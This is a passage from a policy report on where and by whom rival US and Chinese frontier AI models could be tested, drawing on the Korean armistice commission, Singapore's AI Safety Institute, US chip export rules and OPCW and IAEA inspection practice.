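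American officials had a military interest in the commission's withdrawal. In its published diplomatic records, the State Department groups *U.S. Efforts to Secure the Withdrawal of the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission* with papers on bringing advanced weapons into Korea. Inspectors at the ports would have been well placed to see such weapons arrive.

The commission still exists, but it is much smaller than in 1953, when it had about 400 staff. Sweden and Switzerland now each keep five officers in Korea, and two Polish officers join them about twice a year, according to the Swedish Armed Forces. North Korea has not recognised the armistice since 1991, and by the end of 1995 the Czech and Polish delegations had both left the northern side, as Stars and Stripes' *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting* (2007) reported. Communist rule had ended in both countries by then, so North Korea could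 no longer regard them as friendly. A host state's politics can also change this way during a long agreement about AI.

The inspectors in Korea worked on the two sides' own territory and had no secret equipment to store, so the commission is a better precedent for choosing evaluators than for choosing a state to hold model weights.

### A three-part test for a host

The Swiss and Korean cases suggest three conditions that a host should meet:

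- Acceptable to both. Each rival is willing to place something valuable there while the other does the same.
- Dependent on neither. Neither rival can threaten the host's trade, defence or technology badly enough to make it break its promises.
- Able to keep both out. The host can detect and stop the intelligence services of both rivals, even when they work through its own officials or suppliers.

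A state can meet one condition and fail another. The Korean commission began with members acceptable to both sides, but at least some depended on the side that had nominated them. The conditions can also conflict. A host may need foreign chips, security equipment and expert help to keep intruders out, any of which can make it more dependent on one rival.

Few states are independent of both the United States and China, so some try to balance the two. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led group for AI supply chains, in June 2026. Three weeks later it became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization. It has signed an investment deal worth up to $10 billion involving the American chip designer Nvidia, and Chinese direct investment there reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *As US and China form AI blocs, countries are increasingly torn* (2026).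 Dana Masalimova, a former Kazakh diplomat, called her country's position "very precarious". Depending on both powers may make a state more acceptable to them as a host, but it also lets either one put pressure on it.

Switzerland has the strongest claim to neutrality among the usual candidates, though Russia disputes it. The Swiss government largely adopted the European Union's sanctions after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and Moscow now regards Switzerland as a party to the conflict, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. On 27 September 2026 more than 70 percent of Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have barred sanctions against countries at war unless the UN had approved them, as Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reported. China can veto UN Security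 Council sanctions, so the amendment would have given Beijing some assurance that Switzerland would not join Western sanctions in a war, such as one over Taiwan. The foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, said that the country remains neutral and will decide on sanctions case by case.

Before the vote, Ibrahim (2026) pointed out in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral* that Switzerland also relies on digital technology from both rivals. The Crypto AG affair raises doubts about the third condition as well. A Swiss offer to host tests would be more convincing if the law barred Switzerland's intelligence service from working with a foreign one against the site.

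So far, Swiss ministers have publicly offered a less demanding role than hosting tests. Geneva will host the next global AI summit in June 2027. Albert Rösti, the communications minister, said that as a neutral intermediary Switzerland "can offer sound advice", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister*. Giving advice would suit a convener, but Rösti did not propose that Switzerland run tests or hold models.

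The Nordic states would have more trouble with the first condition. All five belong to NATO, so China would have good reason to see any of them as an American ally. Sweden was outside any alliance when it joined the Korean commission, but it entered NATO in 2024. A Nordic state might be more useful as the American nominee in a pair, alongside a state that China chose.

Among the three groups, the Gulf states have done the most to attract foreign data. Bahrain has had a data embassy law since 2018, and the United Arab Emirates has made data embassy agreements with France and Italy, according to Computer Weekly. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law for data centres that would operate under a foreign country's law, according to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025). G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has been promoting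 "digital embassies" to foreign governments, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). None of these offers to store data includes testing a rival's AI model.

The region's largest AI projects also depend heavily on American companies. Abu Dhabi's planned Stargate data centre complex is a joint venture between G42 and partners including OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft, according to King & Spalding's *From Sand to Silicon*. A Chinese owner would be unlikely to leave its model weights with a business partner of its American competitors. A model owner would also have to consider who could get to the machines if fighting reached the site, although Alexander (2026), in *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War*, considers the Gulf states well placed to play a major role in AI.

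## Singapore as a possible host

Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, wants both power blocs to trust it. Its minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, has said it does not need to be an AI superpower. *Singapore's AI ambitions*, an article on the website of the country's Economic Development Board, describes the aim as becoming "a kind of digital Switzerland". Singapore's data centres host cloud services for Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and for China Telecom and Alibaba. So both sides are willing to do business there, but a cloud customer does not have to let a competitor examine its models.

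### The institute and its tests

Singapore's AI Safety Institute is a partnership between the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University, according to its *About Us* page. IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments, while the centre does the technical work with IMDA's support. The institute's mandate is to lead Singapore's AI testing and to help fill gaps in the science of AI safety. The mandate does not include checking whether another state has kept an agreement.

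The Digital Trust Centre has had a $50 million grant since October 2022, probably in Singapore dollars (about US$39 million). The grant pays for all of the centre's research on digital trust, including ways for businesses to share data, so only part of it can have gone to AI safety. The institute's description of itself does not list a separate budget or staff number.

Much of the testing concerns languages other than English. The Singaporeans worked with Canada's institute to examine whether a language model grades other models' answers consistently across languages. This would matter in a test between the United States and China, because two models that behave alike could get different scores if an automatic grader is stricter in Mandarin than in English. The Singaporeans also worked with South Korea's institute to study whether AI agents leak data while doing routine tasks.

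Singapore also led a joint exercise with other countries' institutes in ten languages, including Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay and Telugu. It covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards). The exercise tested whether safeguards developed mainly in English also work in other languages, according to the digital ministry's statement *Singapore Announces New AI Safety Initiatives at the Global AI Action Summit* (MDDI, 2025). The ministry described the method but gave no scores.

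In November 2024 IMDA and Humane Intelligence, a non-profit testing organisation, ran a "red teaming" challenge, in which people try to make a model fail. More than 50 participants from nine countries in Asia and the Pacific looked for cultural stereotypes in the answers of four models: Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION. Anyone can download these models except Claude, which is closed. None came from a Chinese developer.

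These tests gave Singapore practice in writing tasks, agreeing on methods with other governments and comparing results, but they involved few of the secrets that make tests between rivals difficult. Testers can study stereotypes and weak safeguards in a public version of a model, without the unrestricted version that a rival would want tested. The foreign institutes Singapore names as partners in its two-country projects are those of Japan, Canada and South Korea, which are all American allies.

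Singapore is also trying to build a testing industry. A new scheme, AI TAP, will recognise competent testers and help companies find them, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026*. Officials have also promoted an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming generative AI, as Galvez reported in *Singapore pushes faster global AI-standards framework* (2026). A commentary in Asia Times claims that Singapore already leads the race to decide which AI systems are safe to use, although it has only about 4,500 AI practitioners. That may be true for a bank choosing a chatbot, but the bank can ignore a verdict it disagrees with, and the verdict does not accuse a foreign government of building something dangerous, as a test between rival powers might.

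### Bringing researchers together

Singapore has more experience convening meetings. In 2025 it hosted American, Chinese and other researchers at a meeting that produced the Singapore Consensus, which set out priorities for AI safety research. *Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that Southeast Asian countries also need to agree on governance issues that the Consensus does not cover.

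A second meeting followed in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including frontier developers and government safety institutes. According to GovInsider's *Sustained efforts needed to build global trust in an AI-driven era*, the new version of the Consensus focuses on society's resilience, autonomous agents and the risks of open-weight models. Most Chinese developers publish models of this kind, which users can download. Opening the meeting, Teo called hosting such a dialogue a privilege that Singapore does "not take lightly" (*Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, 2026).

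A meeting of this kind puts few secrets at risk and gives Singaporean officials contacts on both sides. Singapore has a longer record of convening states at the United Nations, where it has run the Forum of Small States for more than 30 years. The forum has about 108 members (Teo, 2026, *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*). Small states share many interests, though, so chairing the forum is easier than mediating between two rivals.

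Singapore's IMDA has also worked directly with a Chinese state body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The two have compared their AI governance frameworks point by point so that companies active in both countries don't have to do the same compliance work twice. Singapore has made a similar comparison with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework, as Yew reported in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both* (2026).

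| Singapore's work | Job | What it involved |
|---|---|---|
| Research meetings, 2025 and 2026 | Convening | Discussions and published research priorities |
| Comparisons with American and Chinese frameworks | Convening | Published rules |
| Joint tests with other institutes | Running tests | Prompts, answers and scores |
| Red teaming challenge, 2024 | Running tests | Answers from four publicly available models |

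No public account describes Singapore holding the weights of a closed frontier model, or settling a dispute between two states about one.

### Proposals for a larger role

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower AI development and supported placing outside auditors inside their companies. A Business Times commentary published soon afterwards, *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?*, argues that these steps are not enough because self-policing cannot remove the companies' commercial conflicts of interest. A worldwide slowdown would need methods of verifying compliance that all sides trust, and the commentary proposes Singapore as a convenor and testbed for these methods.

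Singapore could host a testbed for verification methods, which could be much less sensitive than a site for testing secret models. Engineers from both rival powers could bring a tamper-evident seal or a chip-counting device there and try to defeat it on machines running a model that anyone can download. Because the model is already public, a failed seal would not expose any secrets. The rivals could then decide whether to trust the method with a closed model, in Singapore or elsewhere.

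Singapore's ministers have been more cautious. On 24 September Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, spoke at a forum held by Business China, which promotes ties between Singapore and China. He wanted countries to agree on credible ways to evaluate models, especially for whether they can help with cyberattacks or biological research, and on which results should trigger extra safeguards. He also called for incident reporting and for communication channels that stay open "even when competition is intense" (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*).

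Tan did not offer to run such evaluations for the two powers. He thought Singapore should become exceptionally good at turning AI into economic and social value, and compared this with its growth as a financial centre where companies from many countries operate with confidence. The comparison also suggests a limit, because a financial centre can survive losing one of its many customers, but a test site for two rivals would have to close if either left.

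Prime Minister Lawrence Wong spoke of testing two months later, on 21 November, at the end of a visit to China. He said that Singapore wanted to remain open to technologies from different countries, and gave self-driving cars as an example. The Chinese companies Pony.ai and WeRide already run commercial trials in Singapore, and the American company Waymo plans to start a service there in 2028. In these trials each company shows its own product to potential customers. Wong also said that some division might be inevitable in sensitive, high-end areas of technology, and frontier models with dangerous capabilities are clearly among them.

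### The Manus case

Manus, an AI company founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, partly to avoid scrutiny by Western regulators and to raise money abroad more easily. In December it agreed to a $2 billion sale to the American company Meta, but in April 2026 Beijing ordered the companies to undo the deal. Manus's remaining operations in China were enough for Beijing to claim jurisdiction, according to *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore* (Ang, 2026). Sebastian Wiendieck, a lawyer in China, said that regulators had looked "straight through the Singapore holding structure to the technology's Chinese origin".

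Unlike the Manus deal, a test in Singapore would involve no sale for Beijing to block, and a Chinese company would presumably send its model only with Beijing's permission. But the Manus case suggests that Beijing would still treat the model as Chinese technology after it arrived. If relations with Washington worsened during a test, China could order the company to withdraw. Singapore could refuse to return the weights, but Beijing could still put pressure on the company's owners and engineers in China.

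The engineers might need permission to leave China. The chief revenue officer of Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites, told Ang that researchers at some of his Chinese customers could not leave the country without telling the government. If the test site needed such people to get a Chinese model running, Beijing could delay the work without formally leaving the agreement.

### The American order of June 2026

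Washington has shown that it can quickly cut off a foreign tester. In June it used an emergency export control order to limit Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to US nationals, according to *ASEAN can still hedge between America and China on AI* (Wong, Babic and Ilovski, 2026). Ang warned that Singapore could lose access to the strongest American models.

If Singapore's institute had been halfway through testing Mythos for China when the order arrived, Anthropic would have had to close the institute's account, whatever Singapore had promised. Testing a model by query requires its owner to keep providing access, and the owner must obey its own government.

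Moving the weights to Singapore would solve that problem, since nobody could cut off access to a local copy by closing an account. But an order based on nationality could still forbid Anthropic to let Singaporean staff use the copy, so a cautious owner would hesitate to send it. The site could employ only Americans to handle American models, but China would then have less reason to believe the results.

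The legal position of weights has since changed. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of some model weights. The Trump administration never enforced it, and formally removed the control on weights in November 2026. The June order suggests that the removal makes little practical difference for the strongest models, because the government can restrict a single company's models when it wants to. An American owner would need assurance that Washington would let a test finish.

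### The chip rule of November 2026

A host that runs a frontier model itself also needs advanced chips. Since 19 November exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides each application individually. It considers US national security and foreign policy, how effective the country's export controls are and how well it works with BIS on enforcement, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

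Singapore could therefore improve its chances of getting chips by cooperating closely with American officials, but this might make Beijing trust it less. The United Arab Emirates is in a better position because BIS starts from a presumption that it will approve chips for the Emirates, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes.

The main exemption lets companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States receive chips in Singapore without this licence if the exporter sends BIS a monthly report listing the product, quantity, destination and end users. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies in Singapore, expected the rule to affect research institutes and government AI projects that want to own chips more than those that rent from an American cloud provider, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. Renting would be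 the easiest choice for Singapore's institute, but an American company would then operate the machines that ran a Chinese model.

A second part of the rule applies worldwide and requires a licence for chips going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

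A single test would probably need far fewer. Take an invented model with one trillion weights, each stored in one byte:

- Memory for the weights: 1,000 gigabytes
- Memory on one H100: 80 gigabytes
- Chips needed to hold the weights: 1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5, so at least 13

Servers of this kind usually contain eight chips, so the host would use two servers, with 16 chips in total. This is about 2 percent of the threshold, and 750 chips could run 46 copies of the model at once. An evaluator who wanted to make thousands of attempts with AI agents would need more copies, or could run the attempts one after another.

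The threshold covers all the computing power a data centre provides to Chinese companies, including power shared across linked sites. A small test room inside a large commercial data centre might therefore come under the rule because of the centre's other customers, so a separate building would be safer. The rule also covers computing power provided indirectly "for" a Chinese company. It is unclear whether that includes running the company's model in a test when the company has no access to the machines.

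The controls continue after delivery. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a data centre already holding the chips needs new authorisation to start giving Chinese companies access to them above the threshold. A site that began with American models could face new questions from Washington if it added Chinese ones on a large scale. The rule itself does not give the US government a way to turn off chips in Singapore, so a site that lost its licence could probably keep running for a while, but it would have trouble getting replacement or next-generation chips.

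These terms may change because BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and its legal authority is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power as a service was not subject to export controls, because the provider shipped nothing to the customer. A court might agree with the earlier advice, but the licence for shipping chips to Singapore does not depend on that argument.

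BIS (2026) said that the rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. If the two governments agreed on a test site in Singapore, Treasury Secretary Bessent would have a stake in the agreement and might be able to help the site get its chips.

### Whose chips the site would use

Singapore could equip a site in several ways, and in each case one of the rivals would have reason to object:

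| Equipment | American permission | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| Machines rented from an American cloud company | Easiest, because US companies are exempt from the new licence for Singapore | A Chinese owner would have to place its weights on an American company's machines |
| American-designed chips owned by a Singaporean body | Licence, decided case by case | Washington could delay the site or attach conditions that China dislikes |
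| American-designed chips brought by a Chinese company | Licence, which BIS would usually refuse | The Chinese company would probably never receive the chips |
| Chinese-designed chips | Depends on whether US rules cover the particular chip | An American owner would have to place its weights on hardware from the rival's country |

The third option fails even when the Chinese company operates through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that the licence requirement depends on where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, regardless of where the subsidiary is located.

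Singapore could try to satisfy both rivals by running each model on chips from its owner's country. That would protect the owners better but make the results harder to compare. Engineers would have to adapt the test software to two kinds of machine, and a model on the slower machine might finish fewer tasks in the time allowed. Each rival would also have to trust results produced on equipment from the other's country.

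### Megaspeed and American approval

A scandal over Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud computing firm, contributed to the political pressure behind the chip rule. American authorities have spent more than two years investigating whether the company diverted billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says its business was "legitimate and lawful", according to CNA. In the week after the rule took effect, Washington put the company and its Thai and Malaysian subsidiaries on a trade blacklist, as reported in HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

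The allegations are unproven, and they concern where chips went, not whether a guarded site could protect model weights. But they are relevant to how well Singapore can detect misuse by a company on its territory. If large numbers of chips did leave without the government noticing, an American model owner would want to know why the government would notice an intelligence operation against a few racks of servers. However, a small site with permanent guards would be much easier to watch than a commercial cloud business.

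On 1 December, two weeks after the United States announced the rule, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said, "We want Singapore to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres." He said knowing where a chip is installed "answers only half the question", because the United States also needs to know who can use it from abroad. According to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*, Wong said his government could help the United States check on companies in Singapore, and Helberg praised Singapore's cooperation.

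An American model owner would welcome this, but Beijing would have good reason to worry, because Washington largely takes a "trusted" data centre to mean one that keeps Chinese companies from using American chips without permission. If American officials could enter the building or demand records from its operator, a Chinese owner might fear that they would copy the model's weights or study its inference code.

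China might accept some American checks and refuse others. It might let inspectors count the chips and record which organisations use them, since this would reveal little when both governments already knew who was taking part in the test. It might not let them open the servers or log into them, because that would put the model itself at risk. If China refused, Singapore would have to persuade Washington to send advanced chips to a building where American inspectors had less access than they might want elsewhere in the country.

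Singapore has already taken a side in one respect by joining the US-led Pax Silica group, whose only other Southeast Asian member is the Philippines. Wong, Babic and Ilovski call both countries longtime US security allies. The group's architect, Helberg, said in January that he did not want a "purity test" for members that also work with China. But by September, officials in Washington were preparing a letter warning partners that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing", according to a draft seen by Reuters. Such pressure might make it hard for Singapore to treat Chinese and American model owners equally.

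China's leaders have been friendly towards Singapore without endorsing it as a place to test models. According to the Singaporean foreign ministry, as reported by Yew, Wong and Premier Li Qiang discussed international coordination on AI safety during Wong's visit in November and welcomed the comparison of the two countries' governance frameworks. Beijing appears to have taken no public position on whether it would send a model to Singapore or accept a Singaporean assessment of an American one.

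### A smaller first step

Singapore could start with models that Chinese and American developers have already released. Its institute could download a Chinese model, query an American one through an ordinary account and give both the same tasks in English and Mandarin. The Chinese weights would already be public, so it would hardly matter if the institute ran them on machines rented from an American company. Washington could still restrict access to an American model, but it would have less reason to if the model was already sold worldwide.

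The rivals would learn little about each other's most secret models from such a test, but they could use it to check Singapore's work. Laboratories in China and the United States could repeat the test on the downloadable model and compare their scores with Singapore's. They could do the same with the closed model wherever its owner offered access. If Singapore had favoured one side or made mistakes, the comparison might reveal this before either government trusted Singapore with a secret.

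## International bodies as testers

Singapore would have to persuade both rivals that its officials and laws could protect their secrets. An international organisation would instead work under rules its members had negotiated, with staff from many countries. Two such organisations have sent inspectors into secretive places for decades, one to look for chemical weapons and the other for misuse of nuclear material. Only some of their practices would suit a model test.

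### How chemical weapons inspectors protect secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that members of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention do not make or keep such weapons. The United States and China both belong to it. Its inspectors enter working chemical plants, whose owners have trade secrets to protect. Under the convention's verification annex and the OPCW's working practice, a sample goes through five steps:

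1. The inspected state's representatives usually take the sample themselves, at the inspectors' request and in front of them.
2. The state may keep a portion, so that it can dispute a false result later.
3. Where possible, the inspectors analyse the sample on site while the state's representatives watch. Their software has a "blinded" mode that compares the sample with a library of chemicals relevant to the convention and shows only the matches, so the plant's other compounds stay secret.
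4. If the sample has to travel, the OPCW's laboratory divides it, replaces its origin with a code and adds control samples whose contents it knows. At least two designated laboratories then analyse the portions separately.
5. The laboratories report to the OPCW and return whatever is left.

To become and remain a designated laboratory, an institution must regularly pass OPCW tests on samples of unknown content. American and Chinese laboratories have both qualified. A laboratory that wanted to protect its government by reporting a false result would have to guess which coded sample mattered, and a second laboratory might contradict it.

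Control samples would also be useful in AI testing. An international body could give its evaluators several models, including one whose hacking ability it already knew, and distrust any evaluator who misjudged that one. Hiding a model's origin would be harder than hiding a chemical's, because the model's style or its answer to a direct question may reveal who made it.

The convention also protects the rest of the site. Any member that suspects a violation can demand a "challenge inspection" of another member's territory. The inspected state negotiates "managed access" with the inspectors. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical analysis to checking for banned substances. It may also ask the inspectors to choose a few rooms at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to answer their suspicions in another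 way. No member has yet requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well these rules would work between hostile governments.

When the US Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the president to certify that no sample collected in the United States would be sent to a laboratory abroad. A government that would not let chemical samples leave the country would be unlikely to send the weights of its best AI model to an international body.

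### How nuclear inspectors protect secrets

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in Vienna, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Under INFCIRC/153, its standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons, a state may object to an inspector when the agency proposes one or at any later time. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's director general can refer the matter to its Board of Governors.

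A state can use this right to keep out the most capable inspectors as well as suspected spies. In September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced IAEA inspectors, and the director general, Rafael Grossi, condemned the decision. An AI testing body would be especially vulnerable to such refusals because few people are skilled at drawing out a model's full abilities. If a model's owner could reject those few, the remaining evaluators might honestly report a score that was too low.

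Under the same agreement, the agency should ask only for the information it needs and must protect commercial and industrial secrets. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, the agency can examine the drawings on the state's premises and leave them there, as long as it can return to examine them again. If AI testing worked the same way, international evaluators would query the model at the owner's site and take away their notes and scores, but not the weights.

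The United States and China have accepted much less nuclear inspection than most states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises them as two of its five nuclear-weapon states, so they don't have to accept IAEA inspections of all their nuclear material. Both have voluntarily opened some civilian facilities to inspectors but kept their weapons sites closed. The IAEA is therefore a reasonable precedent for testing commercial models but a poor one for testing military models.

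### American spying through the inspections in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Governments lent the commission most of its experts and continued to pay them. Iraq hid equipment and documents, so the inspectors needed intelligence on where to look, and several governments supplied it. Some of that help involved listening to Iraqi communications.

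In January 1999 *The Washington Post* and *The Boston Globe* reported that American intelligence had used this arrangement to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. In March the *Post* reported that American agents had also hidden eavesdropping equipment in the commission's remote monitoring system, without the commission's knowledge, to intercept Iraqi military communications. Much of the evidence came from unnamed American officials, but Scott Ritter, an American who had led inspections, also described extensive US intelligence involvement. The US government said its assistance had served the commission's work, and the commission's chairman, Richard Butler, denied knowingly allowing spying for other purposes.

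Inspection and military intelligence were hard to separate, partly because the security services that protected Saddam were also suspected of hiding the weapons. A recording of their conversations could help an inspector find a document or an air force find a target. Similarly, an evaluator's notes from testing a model's hacking ability could help a government judge a danger or improve its own cyberweapons.

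UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and inspections did not resume until November 2002. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC. Its staff worked under UN contracts and owed their loyalty to the UN. Its chairman, Hans Blix, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted that UNMOVIC give them none in return.

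Requiring UN contracts for AI evaluators would be sensible too, though expensive. An international body would have to compete with AI companies' salaries or borrow people who expected to return to those companies. Contracts also do little to prevent someone from hiding devices in the equipment. In Iraq, the reported device was inside the monitoring system, where an honest inspector might never have noticed it.

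### The Russian operation against the OPCW

The OPCW itself was the target of a close-range hacking operation in 2018. That October, the Dutch defence ministry announced that its military intelligence service had disrupted the operation on 13 April. Four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had travelled to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports and parked a rented car at a hotel beside the OPCW's headquarters. The boot contained equipment for breaking into wireless networks. The Dutch expelled the men the same day.

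One day earlier, the OPCW had confirmed Britain's identification of the nerve agent used against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in England. The Russian officers had also planned to travel on to Switzerland, where the Spiez laboratory does work for the OPCW. American prosecutors charged the four men and three other GRU officers in October. Russia denied that they had been on a hacking mission and called the trip routine. The OPCW said it had noticed more hostile cyber activity since early 2018 and had taken measures against it, which it did not describe in detail.

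The attempt against the OPCW failed largely because of the host country's intelligence service. A testing body in a state with weaker counterintelligence might not have learned of the operation. The interest in Spiez also points to a drawback of using several laboratories. A second evaluator makes a false result harder to arrange, but it gives a thief another building to attack. That risk is worth taking with chemical samples, since each laboratory holds only a little material and a few findings, but it would not be if every evaluator received a copy of the model's weights.

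### Why a model is not like a chemical sample

A spy who steals a chemical sample may learn that a plant made a certain compound, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets the whole model. The convention's rule about returning unused samples would not help with weights, because returning a file does not show that nobody kept another copy.

The blinded software also depends on the convention's agreed list of relevant chemicals and chemical families, which lets the instrument ignore everything else. Rival governments have no comparable list of forbidden AI abilities, and an evaluator may need to read a long answer to judge whether it would help somebody make a weapon. A finding about a chemical sample also stays true of that sample, whereas an AI model's score may soon describe a version nobody uses, because the company can retrain the model the following week.

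These differences matter most if the international body holds the weights. If its staff instead query the model on the owner's premises, the nuclear precedent for sensitive drawings fits fairly well, because the owner keeps the weights and can watch the staff. The rival still faces the usual drawbacks of testing by query. The record of both inspectorates therefore supports having an international body test models much more strongly than having one hold the weights.

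### The institutes' network and China's counterpart

The closest thing to a group of international evaluators is a network of government AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests, including the multilingual exercise that Singapore led, but the network is a forum for cooperation and has no power to inspect a country or company.

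China was not a founding member, and for some time it was unclear whether it would take part in the institutes' meetings and joint tests, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) described. Beijing would be unlikely to see a network that includes the United States and many of its allies as neutral, but the network could still develop test methods that both sides later use.

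In February 2025 China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), alongside an AI summit in Paris. The most detailed account is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation. The paper drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China abroad, and that the association did not appear structured to test frontier models independently.

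CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, with its address at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. Its leaders say it has the government's support. Singer and colleagues find this credible but could not establish the exact relationship. In a test between rivals, the United States would need to know whether a promise from CnAISDA bound the Chinese government or only the experts who made it.

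Some of CnAISDA's members do test models. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence have examined risks ranging from outputs that harm China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues say the quality and nature of this work are sometimes unclear. Their study dates from June 2025, and China's testing capacity may have grown since. The study suggests that China could find evaluators for a joint project, even if CnAISDA only introduced them to foreign partners.

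### The UN panel and China's new organisation

The UN General Assembly agreed in August 2025 to create an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel covers only non-military uses and has no authority to inspect data centres or demand access to models. The United States nevertheless voted against the list of members in February 2026. It seems unlikely to consent to a UN body that tests models when it opposed a panel that only writes reports.

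China has meanwhile started an organisation outside the UN. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the ceremony. He called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

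By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to approve the agreement creating it, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman cited in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (曹 and 孙, 2026). He said the organization would focus on practical cooperation and on building up developing countries' abilities. Tatar-inform's *Кабмин РФ принял соглашение о создании всемирной организации по ИИ* reports that Russia's government has also accepted the agreement, whose aims include widening access to AI technology and promoting safe and trustworthy systems.

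None of these aims is a mandate to test frontier models. WAICO could acquire one later, since "safe" systems need some form of evaluation, but it would make a poor intermediary between the United States and China. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reported that the agreement calls for an independent organisation. However, WAICO's headquarters will be in Shanghai, where an American model owner would face the same danger of seizure or covert entry as at any other site in China. WAICO might be more useful for testing models that its members want to buy, since the developer has a commercial reason to cooperate and need not hand over any weights.

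### Inspecting computing instead of models

A new organisation could be designed to need fewer secrets. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to detect data centres that break an agreement or training runs that exceed an agreed limit. Five require little or no access to the suspected country: satellite and thermal images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs records and financial intelligence. Two others rely on chips that report their location or use.

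The remaining three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. At a developer, inspectors would interview staff, audit documents and training records, and perhaps review code. They could do this without receiving the weights, but they would learn a good deal about how the company works. RAND's warning that a short conversation can pass on valuable know-how applies to these interviews.

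Wasil and colleagues also describe how a state might evade each method. It could put a data centre underground, build one inside a power plant to disguise its energy use, or buy equipment through shell companies. They suggest combining methods so that one catches what another misses. But none of the ten methods would show whether a finished model can write a computer virus, so they could supplement a capability test but not replace it. Wasil and colleagues leave the international body's powers, voting rules and response to violations to future research.

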